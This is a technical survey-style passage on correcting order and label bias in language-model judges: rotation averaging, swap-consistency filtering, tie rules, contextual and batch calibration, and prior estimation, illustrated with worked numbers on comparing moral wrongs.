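Some evaluators ask a model to pick the worst of several wrongs, or to choose a score from a list. K options can be arranged in K! orders, which is 24 for four options and 5,040 for seven, so evaluators usually use only some of them. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) compares several such subsets. One contains the rotations of a single order, such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A smaller one contains only one order and its reverse.

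| Set | Orders for four options | Does each option take each position equally often? | Does each option precede each other option equally often? | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24 | Yes | Yes | Every pair equally often |
| Rotations of ABCD | 4 | Yes | No: A precedes B in three of four | A and C are never adjacent |
| ABCD and its reverse | 2 | No: B is never first or last | Yes | The same in both orders |
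| Rotations and their reverses | 8 | Yes | Yes | A and C are never adjacent |

With two options, all these sets contain the same two orders, apart from repeats.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, explain why rotations are enough if the bias depends only on position. For K options, they average each option's log-probabilities over K rotations and rescale the results to add up to 1. With two options, this is the same as averaging log-odds. In each rotation, an option's log-probability is its own score plus the bias of its position, minus a constant shared by all options. Every option occupies each position once over the K rotations, so the total bias is the same for every option. The biases and constants therefore cancel, and only the differences between the scores remain.

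With three or more options, however, the two ways of averaging can pick different winners. Suppose option A receives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.30 in three rotations, B receives 0.09, 0.50 and 0.50, and C receives the rest. A has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.42 to B's 0.36. Averaging the log-probabilities, then exponentiating and normalising, puts B ahead by 0.46 to 0.39, because a single very low probability sharply lowers an option's average log-probability.

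In practice the bias depends on more than position. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on two tasks with 20 options each, sorting banking queries and newsgroup posts. Before averaging, reversing the list of options changed about 33% of answers on both tasks. After averaging over 20 rotations, reversing the list still changed 14% of answers for banking queries and 18% for newsgroup posts. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points, respectively, and every model improved on both tasks.

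On a task with two options, averaging reduced the flip rate from 18% to zero. Averaging guarantees this result because both starting orders produce the same two prompts, and so the same average. A flip rate of zero after averaging is therefore no evidence that the average reflects the model's preference. Accuracy on this task did not clearly improve. Among the models whose accuracy changed, three got better and four got worse.

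The remaining flips in long lists arise because rotation keeps almost all neighbours together, and a model can treat an option differently depending on which options are near it. *IJev* (2026) points out that the orders of K options fall into (K − 1)! circles, and that rotating an order never moves it to another circle. Three options have two circles, ABC and ACB, and 20 options have about 10¹⁷. Ok and colleagues note that the flip rate across rotations is therefore only a lower bound on the flip rate across all orders.

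Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them. The answer no longer depends on the order in which the user listed the options, but it still depends on which circle alphabetical order happens to produce. The method in *IJev* starts from an order based on separate yes-or-no scores for each option. It reorders the options by their averaged probabilities after each round, then averages over the rounds. This average can include more than one circle, although the flip rate is again zero by construction.

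### Whether averaging improves the results

Averaging can make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers need a standard such as human ratings, which is easier to find for essays and summaries than for moral comparisons.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that score a text by choosing from a list of descriptions for scores 1 to 5. This makes scoring a multiple-choice question, so position bias can affect the score. When each description appeared in each position equally often, an unbiased model would have chosen each position 20% of the time. In judgments of summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position about 28% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last about 31% of the time. Telling the models to ignore the order barely changed the bias.

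Their correction, balanced permutation, uses the five rotations of the list and the five rotations of its reverse, so that every score appears twice in every position. They compared it with ten random orders and with ten repetitions of the usual order, using six models and two sets of human ratings. Balanced permutation agreed with the human ratings better than the usual order did in 8 of 12 cases and never did clearly worse. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083, and the clearest gains were mostly for strongly biased models.

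Balanced permutation had no clear advantage over random orders in 10 of the 12 cases. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Ten random orders also put each score in each position twice on average, so the lack of a clear advantage does not mean that balance is unimportant. The result also does not carry over to pairs, because two random orders of two options are the same half of the time, while exact balance needs no more calls.

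In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) tested a correction for pairwise judgments. Five models compared student essays, and the researchers converted 5,000 comparisons into scores. In the corrected version, the models saw each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie unless the two verdicts agreed. When neither verdict is a tie, this rule gives the same result as the arithmetic mean of one answer per order. If one order gives a win and the other a tie, the mean is 0.75, but the rule records a tie (0.5).

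The table shows how often verdicts changed with the order and how much the correction changed agreement with human graders. The measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Model | Flip rate, ASAP essays | Change in agreement | Flip rate, TOEFL11 essays | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | +0.006 | 51.4% | +0.026 |
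| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | +0.005 | 39.0% | +0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | +0.009 | 23.8% | +0.005 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | −0.003 | 10.5% | −0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | +0.004 | 17.0% | −0.003 |

The gains were small and occurred mostly in the models whose verdicts flipped most often between orders, although Mistral-7B gained little on the ASAP essays despite a flip rate of 43%. One likely reason for the small gains is that the researchers had sampled the pairs in random order, which already cancels much of the position bias in scores based on thousands of comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders would help much more in a test for cycles among seven wrongs, because the result depends on each of the 21 verdicts.

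## Keeping only the verdicts that survive a swap

Averaging gives every pair a number, even when the verdicts from the two orders contradict each other. A swap-consistency filter keeps a verdict only if the same option wins in both orders. The filter needs two answers per pair but no token probabilities, so it works with any model that will answer the question.

### Drop, tie or abstain

An evaluator who filters still has to decide how to record a pair whose verdict flips. If the evaluator drops the pair, later calculations run as if it had never been judged. Scoring it as a tie keeps it in the data and usually gives each option half a win. Abstaining, like dropping, leaves the pair without a verdict, but the evaluator lists such pairs and reports the coverage, the share of pairs that still have a verdict.

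If the prompt allows the model to answer "tie", it may pick a winner in one order and answer "tie" in the other. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) describes a strict rule that discards such a pair and a lenient rule that accepts the single winner. Neither rule gives a verdict when the model picks opposite winners in the two orders.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed the tie rule in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced MT-Bench. They described the rule as a conservative remedy for position bias and random placement of the answers as a more aggressive one. They also compared the judges with human voters on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous chatbots, counting flips as ties in one analysis and leaving out all ties in another.

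| Judge | Agreement with humans, flips as ties | Agreement with humans, ties left out | Votes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

With ties left out, the three judges look almost equally good, because the lead GPT-4 had gained by flipping less often has mostly gone. Part of the general rise is also arithmetic, since random answers would agree 33% of the time with three possible verdicts and 50% with two. (The remaining votes also exclude those on which the human declared a tie.)

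The rule is still common. In *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report that developers also use it widely when generating preference data for training. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models' abilities in Lao, counts a tie as half a win for each side and averages the results from the two orders.

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks four models by their research proposals, using only the pairs in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders. These made up 950 of the 1,200 pairs, and the paper publishes the other 250 separately. Scoring all 250 as ties left the ranking unchanged. When all 250 were assigned adversarially, the two stronger models stayed above the two weaker ones, although the order within each tier could change.

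The same check takes little computation for moral comparisons. If swapping the order changes the verdict on six of the 21 pairs among seven wrongs, there are only 64 ways to settle those six, and a computer can go through them all to see which parts of the ranking never change.

### What a flip does and does not show

In the example of wounding (A), betrayal (B) and desecration (C), an order effect of 1 makes the verdicts on all three pairs flip when the order is swapped. Dropping the pairs leaves no data, scoring them as ties makes the three wrongs equal, and abstaining gives a coverage of zero. No version of the filter produces a ranking, whereas averaging the probabilities recovers the ranking A, B, C. If the order effect were 0.5, only the A–C verdict would survive, so the evaluator would learn that wounding is worse than desecration but not where betrayal ranks.

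A flip shows only that the order effect outweighs the model's preference, which can still be considerable. The tie rule, however, treats a flip as a sign that the model has no preference, and Li and colleagues describe it as an inability to tell the candidates apart with confidence.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) provides evidence against the usual reading. Four models compared search results and, in nearly a third of cases, tied an unacceptable passage with the best one, mostly because their preference changed with the order. In about 75% of the tied pairs, the model gave contradictory verdicts in the two orders, each with confidence above 0.95.

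If such confidences are choice probabilities, the filter can record a tie even when the model has a clear preference. Suppose a model picks A with probability 0.999 when A comes first and 0.04 when A comes second. The log-odds are 6.9 and −3.2. Half their difference is the order effect, about 5.0, and their average is the preference for A, about 1.9. Without the order effect, the model would choose A 87% of the time.

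When a verdict survives the swap, the model's more likely answer is the same in both orders. If that answer is A, both log-odds are positive, and so is their average. The verdict therefore has the right direction as long as coming first helps both options of a pair equally, however large the order effect is and however much it differs between pairs.

The filter can prevent an error that averaging makes. In the earlier case where reading about the wounding first made the desecration seem milder, both averages gave the wrong answer. The filter gives no verdict there because the two orders produce different verdicts.

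### Close pairs disappear first

The filter removes some kinds of pairs more often than others. Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts survived a swap. When it compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of Claude-v1, which was closer in quality, 67.5% did. Survival also varied by topic. 86% of verdicts on mathematics and coding survived, but only 36% of those on the humanities, so a filtered average over all topics gives mathematics and coding more weight than the evaluator intended.

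When Wang and colleagues compared proposals, the filter removed 72 of the 200 comparisons between the two best models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 16 between GPT-5.2 and the lowest-ranked model, DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 won 90 of the 128 remaining comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 70%. If the 72 removed comparisons count as half a win each, its win rate falls to 63%.

Filtering exaggerates preferences even within a single pair, if the evaluator samples answers at temperature 1 and repeats the procedure many times. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of choosing A when it comes first and second. A wins in both orders with probability p₁p₂, and B with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The log-odds of A among the surviving verdicts are therefore:

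log [p₁p₂ / ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))] = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = 2s

In the log-odds of the surviving verdicts, the order effect cancels but the preference s doubles. In the example of three wrongs, A would win 69% of the surviving verdicts against B, compared with 60% if the model had no order effect, and 83% against C, compared with 69%. To recover the strength of the preference, an evaluator can halve the log-odds.

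Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that losing close pairs matters little when the aim is to rank many items, because a flip between near-equals hardly moves either of them in the ranking. They had six models compare school texts for readability, presenting each pair in both orders. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, and for 9% of the closest quarter. Yet with flips treated as ties, its ranking of 200 texts correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano, which gave the same verdict for 78% of pairs, reached 0.69.

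In a large ranking, comparisons with the many texts ranked far from a given text help to place it. In a ranking of seven wrongs, each wrong has only six comparisons, and the close ones may be those the evaluator wants to know about.

The filter also keeps narrow verdicts. At temperature 0, a pair survives even if the model chooses A with probability 0.55 in one order and 0.52 in the other. *SCOPE* (2026) instead combines the probabilities from both orders and abstains when the result is too close to an even split, as defined by a threshold. It guarantees that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit, provided the new pairs are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold. The guarantee also requires pairs with known right answers, which are rare in moral comparisons.

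### How many triples remain testable

Testing a triple for a cycle requires a verdict on all three of its pairs. If each pair survives the swap independently with probability q, all three survive with probability q³. At 70% coverage, 0.7³ = 34% of triples remain, or about 12 of the 35 that seven wrongs form. At 50% coverage, between four and five remain.

However, pairs rarely survive the swap independently of one another. If seven wrongs are evenly spaced on the model's scale and only neighbours flip, the filter removes six of the 21 pairs, for a coverage of 71%. Only the 10 triples that contain no neighbours can then be tested. If the six flipping pairs instead all involve the same wrong, perhaps because its description is ambiguous, coverage is still 71%, but the 20 triples among the other six wrongs can be tested. An evaluator should therefore count the testable triples directly. Treating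 flips as ties keeps every pair, but the number of cycles then depends on how the test handles ties.

Coverage varies widely in practice. Huang and colleagues had five judges compare edited images, with ties allowed. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same verdict in both orders for 90% of pairs, and Qwen3.5-plus did so for 35%. Swapping the images reversed 60.9% of Qwen's verdicts, whereas repeating an identical prompt reversed 10.5%, so random variation accounts for little of the loss. If Qwen's verdicts survived independently at the 35% rate, about 4% of triples would keep all three verdicts.

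### Coverage and selective accuracy

When the correct answers are known, researchers can test whether the verdicts that survive a swap are more often right. Ji and Ding (2026) did this in *Rehearse* for a system that improves machine-learning code by trial and error. Before each expensive training run, a judge model compares two proposed changes and predicts which will help more. The judge sees each pair in both orders and abstains if its verdicts differ, a rule they call strict consensus. They report coverage and selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the pairs that received a verdict.

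They tested three judge models on 296 pairs in which one change had improved the code and the other had not. On average, selective accuracy was 79.5% and coverage 82.4%, which amounts to 655 correct verdicts, 169 wrong ones and 176 abstentions per 1,000 pairs. Strict consensus also reduced the spread between repeated runs from 5.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Averaging two independent runs would have reduced it only to about 3.6, so the extra calls don't fully explain the improvement; the filter also removes the pairs whose answers are least stable.

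Verdicts that survived a swap were not always accurate. On a larger set of 366 pairs, Ji and Ding compared decisions made early in a project with those made after at least three successful changes. Selective accuracy fell from 82.8% to 56.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while coverage rose from 76% to 85%. Wrong verdicts therefore grew from about 13% of all pairs to 37%, although coverage alone would have suggested that the judge was improving. When the judge was also given the results of similar past attempts, selective accuracy on the late decisions was 83.5%, at a coverage of 77%. The judge had lacked information, which a swap cannot detect because the same information is missing in both orders.

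In their work on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but they kept the original prompt, partly because the examples might have introduced new biases. For moral comparisons without an answer key, an evaluator can report coverage but not selective accuracy, and high coverage shows only that order rarely changes the verdict.

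### Why a forced choice hides indifference

Some flips do come from real indifference. The proof by Zhang and colleagues that a forced choice cannot show how many rests on a simple construction. Suppose a model would call two wrongs equal with probability u if it could, and otherwise chooses A with probability q. Its free answers would be:

A: (1 − u)q

Tie: u

B: (1 − u)(1 − q)

If the prompt forbids ties and the model splits its would-be ties between A and B in the same proportions as its other verdicts, it chooses A with probability q whatever the value of u. A q of 0.60 therefore fits both a model that would never answer "equal" and one that, if allowed, would answer A 6% of the time, B 4% and "equal" 90%. In a simulation of 1,000 comparisons, Zhang and colleagues recorded each true tie at random as a win for A or B. The estimated probability of a tie was still about 0.1 too low at the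 end, but the error disappeared when they recorded ties as ties.

Keeping only the verdicts that survive a swap can mistake indifference for preference and preference for indifference. At temperature 1, an indifferent model with no order effect chooses each option half the time, so its two answers agree in half of all pairs, and the filter records those as wins. A model with clear preferences but a strong order effect often changes its answer when the order is swapped, and the tie rule records those changes as indifference.

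To measure indifference, the evaluator must offer a third answer, such as "equally wrong", in both orders. Showing the model the same wrong twice tests whether it uses this answer sensibly, since a tie is then the only right answer. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested this way always declared a tie. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because recognizing that two texts are identical is much easier than recognizing that two different wrongs are equally bad.

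## Calibrating against an input without content

Contextual calibration needs the model's answer to each pair in only one order, whereas averaging and filtering need it in both. The evaluator first gives the model a prompt with nothing to judge, measures how far the answer leans towards one slot, and subtracts that lean from the answers to real pairs.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for GPT-3 and compared it to zeroing a weighing scale. In machine learning, "calibration" more often means matching confidence to accuracy, so that 80% of the answers a model gives with a confidence of 0.80 are right. Checking this requires an answer key. Zeroing needs no answer key, so evaluators can use it for moral comparisons, but a corrected choice probability of 0.80 still doesn't mean that the verdict has an 80% chance of being right.

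### Turning a placeholder into a constant

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few solved examples, such as film reviews marked Positive or Negative, followed by a new review to classify. Reordering the same four examples could raise the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%. The model was biased towards labels that were frequent among the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt, and towards words that were common in its training text. Together, these biases usually produced a simple shift in the probabilities towards one label. For one prompt that biased the model towards Positive, raising the cut-off for that answer from 0.50 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

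Contextual calibration estimates such a cut-off without labelled data. The evaluator keeps the instructions and examples, replaces the new review with "N/A", and records the probability the model gives each answer. Zhao and colleagues also used "[MASK]" and an empty string, and averaged the three results. They then divided each answer's probability on a real review by its average on the placeholders, and chose the answer with the larger ratio. Dividing the ratios by their sum turns them back into probabilities.

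In one prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 0.618 when the review was just "N/A". Suppose it gives Positive 0.58 on a real review. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for Positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for Negative. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, Negative has a probability of 0.54, so the verdict changes from Positive to Negative.

With two answers, this division is a subtraction on the log-odds scale. If p is the probability of one answer on real content and p₀ its probability on the placeholder, the corrected log-odds are:

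log [(p / p₀) / ((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))] = log [p / (1 − p)] − log [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The last term is the same for every question, so the method subtracts one constant throughout.

The correction raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But the size of the constant, and therefore the accuracy, depends on the placeholder. On film reviews with one solved example, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the placeholder, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

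### Placeholders in both slots

An evaluator can adapt the method to pairs by writing "N/A" as both Situation 1 and Situation 2 and asking which is morally worse. The two options are identical, so their score gap is zero, and the log-odds of choosing the first are an estimate of b. As with an ordinary swap, this estimate includes any label bias.

The evaluator can also put the same real wrong in both slots. The gap is again zero, but the prompt is still about wrongs. Doing this with seven wrongs gives seven estimates of b, and if these differ by more than sampling noise, b is not the same for every pair.

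In the earlier example, wounding (A), betrayal (B) and desecration (C) had scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and b was 1. If the model chooses the first of two placeholders 73% of the time, the estimated constant is 1.0, but at 57% it is only 0.28. The table shows the log-odds of choosing the first option under each correction, with the probability in brackets.

| First option – second option | Uncorrected | Placeholder rate 0.73 | Placeholder rate 0.57 |
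|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | 1.4 (0.80) | 0.4 (0.60) | 1.12 (0.75) |
| B – C | 1.4 (0.80) | 0.4 (0.60) | 1.12 (0.75) |
| C – A | 0.2 (0.55) | −0.8 (0.31) | −0.08 (0.48) |
| C – B | 0.6 (0.65) | −0.4 (0.40) | 0.32 (0.58) |
| B – A | 0.6 (0.65) | −0.4 (0.40) | 0.32 (0.58) |
| A – C | 1.8 (0.86) | 0.8 (0.69) | 1.52 (0.82) |

Calibrating with a rate of 0.73 recovers the model's own preferences from a single order. The cycle in the first three rows disappears, and the ranking is A, B, C regardless of the order in which the evaluator shows each pair.

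A rate of 0.57 also ends that cycle, because A now narrowly beats C. But the results for A–B and B–C still depend on the order, since the remaining order effect of 0.72 exceeds the gap of 0.4 in each pair. The evaluator who showed C–B, B–A and C–A now gets a cycle instead of a reversed ranking. Two of the eight possible layouts produce a cycle, as many as without any correction. In this example, every pair is judged correctly in both orders only if the placeholder rate lies between about 0.65 and 0.80. Above that range, the correction overshoots and the second slot starts to win.

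Calibration takes fewer calls than showing each pair in both orders. Comparing seven wrongs takes 21 calls plus three for the placeholders, instead of 42. Without token probabilities this advantage disappears, because repeating the placeholder prompt 21 times would bring the total to 42 calls and still leave a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points. If the evaluator already has both orders and averages the log-odds, calibration doesn't change the result, because it lowers one of the two log-odds by the constant and raises the other by the same amount.

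### When an empty prompt misleads

Contextual calibration assumes that the model's bias on an input without content equals its bias on real content. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that the two differed sharply when GPT-J, a small open model, classified tweets as hateful or neutral. GPT-J showed no preference for either answer when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets. They also found that calibrating with "N/A" on sentiment tasks biased GPT-J towards the positive label.

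Both slots in a pairwise judgment contain words from the same subject, so those words would not favour one slot the way they favoured "hate". But the subject could still change how strongly the model leans towards the first slot. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats studies from political science, gives some evidence that the lean depends on the question. The same model's bias on the probability scale was −0.036 in one study, towards the second slot, and 0.003 in another. The flip rates were almost the same, 8.8% and 8.5%, but the flips went in different directions. A constant measured for one question is therefore unreliable for correcting another.

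*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the bias depends on the examples in the prompt. When the examples change from question to question, a single constant corrects only part of the bias, and measuring a new constant each time takes a lot of computation.

The best-known failure occurs on tasks with two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested contextual calibration on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. When both texts are replaced with "N/A", the model tends to answer that the second follows from the first, because they are identical. Calibration treats this sensible answer as a bias and penalizes it on real questions. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM 2-S, but rose from 64.7% to 69.7% for the larger PaLM 2-L.

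A forced choice between two wrongs avoids this error, because identical texts give no reason to choose either slot. The error returns if the prompt allows a tie. Suppose that when both slots contain "N/A", the model answers "equally wrong" with probability 0.98, and "1" and "2" with probability 0.01 each. On a real pair, it gives the tie 0.90, the first option 0.06 and the second 0.04. Dividing the real pair's probabilities by the "N/A" probabilities and renormalizing lowers the tie to 0.08 and raises the first option to 0.55, which erases a clear judgment that the two are equally wrong.

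### Random words and the mean of a batch

Fei and colleagues responded with domain-context calibration, which replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts. They draw as many words as an average text contains, repeat this 20 times, average the answer probabilities, and divide by these averages as before. They tested GPT-J on three sets of tweets, with no solved examples in the prompt. Its macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives every class equal weight, was 56.0 without correction, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration.

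Random words are less reliable when the input has two texts, because the model may find accidental relations between the texts. On QNLI, Zhou and colleagues measured 65.6% accuracy for PaLM 2-S with this method, still far below the uncorrected 81.2%. In a moral comparison, one set of random words may also sound worse than the other, so the evaluator would have to swap their order too. The 20 extra calls use almost as much compute as showing 21 real pairs in the other order.

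The batch calibration that Zhou and colleagues propose uses no artificial input. It takes the average answer over a batch of M real questions as the bias. With two answers, the constant is the mean log-odds:

c = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_M) / M

Here each ℓ is the log-odds of the same answer, such as "1", on a different question. The method needs no extra calls, and about ten unlabelled questions were enough for good results. On QNLI, it brought PaLM 2-S to 82.5% and PaLM 2-L to 87.9%.

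Batch calibration assumes that the content of the batch favours neither answer on average. For pairs, the mean log-odds of choosing the first option are b plus the mean score gap, so this mean is the right constant to subtract only if the mean gap is zero. Counterbalancing guarantees a mean gap of zero, because every gap appears once with each sign. The six uncorrected log-odds in the table add up to 6.0, so their mean is 1.

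If each pair is shown in only one order, the correction can create a cycle. Suppose the evaluator always shows the worse option first, as A–B, B–C and A–C. The log-odds are 1.4, 1.4 and 1.8, which already give the correct ranking. Subtracting their mean of 1.53 leaves −0.13, −0.13 and 0.27, so the model now seems to choose B over A, C over B and A over C.

Showing each option equally often in each slot, as in A–B, B–C and C–A, brings the mean log-odds back to 1 if the preferences come from scores. If the preferences form a cycle, subtracting the mean can remove it. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4, all three log-odds are 1.4, and subtracting their mean leaves 0 for every pair, the same result as indifference. A test for cycles therefore needs both orders of every pair, and with both, subtracting the batch mean adds nothing to averaging the log-odds across the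 two orders.

Yes-or-no moral questions have no comparable safeguard. Suppose a model answers whether each of five acts is wrong, and the log-odds of "yes" are 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1. Subtracting their mean, 1.8, leaves the fourth act with log-odds of −0.8. Its probability of "yes" falls from 0.73 to 0.31 only because most of the other acts in the batch are worse. A high mean can come from a model that says "yes" too readily or from a list that consists mostly of wrong acts, and the method corrects for both in the same way. Swapping the answer words in the prompt does not help, because the acts remain the same.

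### Tests on later models

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, ran ten models on 279 tasks and found that contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all and worsened the bias of instruction-tuned models. Calibrating with random in-domain words helped mainly when the prompt contained few or no examples. They recommend measuring bias separately from accuracy, since a correction can improve one and leave the other almost unchanged.

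Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested a method close to batch calibration on 12 open models. RBCorr averages each answer's log-probability over 100 calibration questions and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on the remaining questions. Each answer must be correct equally often in the calibration set, which removes the risk of a one-sided batch but requires an answer key. Counterbalanced pairs meet this condition without an answer key.

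They compared the three methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the range of accuracy changes, in percentage points, for the version without instruction tuning.

| Questions | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (four sets) | +6.6 to +11.8 | +6.0 to +26.5 | +6.6 to +28.9 |
| Three answers (two sets) | +8.7 to +11.7 | +4.3 to +8.8 | +5.4 to +9.9 |
| Four answer letters (four sets) | −14.0 to −9.5 | −0.7 to +0.3 | −0.7 to +0.2 |

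On the questions with four lettered options, contextual calibration also made the answers much less evenly distributed over the letters. It lowered the instruction-tuned version's score on these questions by at most 1.7 points. A moral comparison has two possible answers, like the yes-or-no questions, but the model answers with an option's number, much as it answers the multiple-choice questions with a letter. It is therefore unclear from these results how well placeholders work for pairs.

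Bhatt and Ivanova then took corrections from one setting and applied them in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers between datasets and 10% of transfers between models or prompt formats succeeded. An evaluator should therefore measure the constant again after changing the model or the wording of the question.

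Contextual calibration also did poorly in a direct test of stability. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* applied it to Qwen3-8B on five datasets and reversed the order of the answer labels. Calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and raised the flip rate by 3.3.

Longer options need a further adjustment when a model writes out its choice instead of a number, because an option's probability is then the product of its token probabilities and tends to fall with length. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities and divides it by the option's average probability on five placeholders. Across eight datasets, this normalized contextual calibration improved macro-F1 by 6.9 to 8.8 points over the next best method, depending on the model. Contextual calibration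 without the length adjustment overcompensated in favour of long options. On a dataset with 77 kinds of banking query, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.1 with the unadjusted method and 59.5 with the normalized one. But on two datasets with few, simple options, the normalized method did worse than no correction.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, wrote these methods as a single rule, which picks an answer when its log-odds exceed a threshold c. The methods differ only in how they set c. Guo and Yuan tested the rule on five models with eight or nine billion parameters, which classified texts using pairs of label words such as "safe" and "unsafe". In 45 of 86 combinations of model and word pair, the model gave nearly the same answer whatever the text. The table shows in how many of these 45 each threshold restored a reasonable balance between the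 two answers.

| Method | Source of the threshold | Repaired, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Placeholders after the usual examples | 16 |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task | 16 |
| Null-prompt calibration | A prompt without content | 16 |
| Pointwise mutual information | The same text without the examples | 4 |
| Batch calibration | The mean over all texts tested | 45 |

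Subtracting the mean almost forces a balance between the two answers when the test set contains equal numbers of both, as it did here. Accuracy also recovered in 36 of the 45 cases, which is better evidence for batch calibration. With four labels instead of two, batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 cases and contextual calibration repaired 49. Normalized contextual calibration repaired none of the 15 cases on which Guo and Yuan tried it.

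The pairs added later included "moral" and "immoral". With examples in the prompt, four of the five models leaned heavily towards "immoral". Two of these four had leaned towards "moral" without the examples, so a constant measured that way would have had the wrong sign for those two.

Guo and Yuan could partly predict when placeholders would fail. They estimated the share of the bias that placeholders exposed by dividing the log-odds on placeholders by the mean log-odds on real texts, ignoring signs. Among the most severe cases, contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 with a share below 0.55 and four of the five with a share of at least 0.8. In the example of the three wrongs, a placeholder rate of 0.57 corresponds to a share of only 0.28. An evaluator can estimate this share for moral comparisons by measuring b on a few real pairs shown in both orders.

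## Estimating a model's prior over option letters

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduced PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation") for multiple-choice tests. The method measures a model's bias on real questions instead of placeholders, and it needs no answer key. The evaluator shows the model a small sample of the questions with the options in several orders and estimates how strongly the model favours each answer letter. The model answers every other question only once, and the evaluator divides its probability for each letter by the estimated preference for that letter.

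### Separating the letter from the content

PriDe treats the probability of each letter as a product of two parts:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(content shown under that letter)

The prior is the model's preference for the letter independent of the content, and the belief is its preference based on the content alone. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the four products by their sum turns them into probabilities. The letters stay in their usual order, so the prior includes position bias as well as label bias.

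Suppose a model has to pick the worst of four wrongs. Based on content alone, its probabilities are 0.4 for wounding, 0.3 for betrayal, 0.2 for theft and 0.1 for desecration, but its prior favours the letters A, B, C and D in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. The evaluator rotates the options so that each wrong appears once under each letter.

| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Betrayal 0.53 | Wounding 0.36 | Theft 0.09 | Desecration 0.02 |
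| 2 | Desecration 0.27 | Betrayal 0.40 | Wounding 0.27 | Theft 0.07 |
| 3 | Theft 0.53 | Desecration 0.13 | Betrayal 0.20 | Wounding 0.13 |
| 4 | Wounding 0.71 | Theft 0.18 | Desecration 0.04 | Betrayal 0.07 |

The model picks betrayal twice, theft once and wounding once, although its underlying judgment ranks wounding as the worst. To find the prior, the evaluator takes the geometric mean of each column. For A this is the fourth root of 0.53 × 0.27 × 0.53 × 0.71, or 0.48. The other columns give 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06. Dividing all four by their sum gives 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07, again in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1.

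This works for the same reason that averaging over rotations cancels position bias, except that here the beliefs cancel instead. Every column contains each of the four beliefs once, so only the prior differs between columns.

The evaluator repeats this for each question in the sample and averages the priors. Suppose the average is again 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07, and that the model gives the four letters 0.46, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.06 on a new question. Dividing by the prior and rescaling gives 0.20, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.21, so the answer changes from A to C. The sampled questions don't need this step, because the evaluator can average their probabilities over the rotations.

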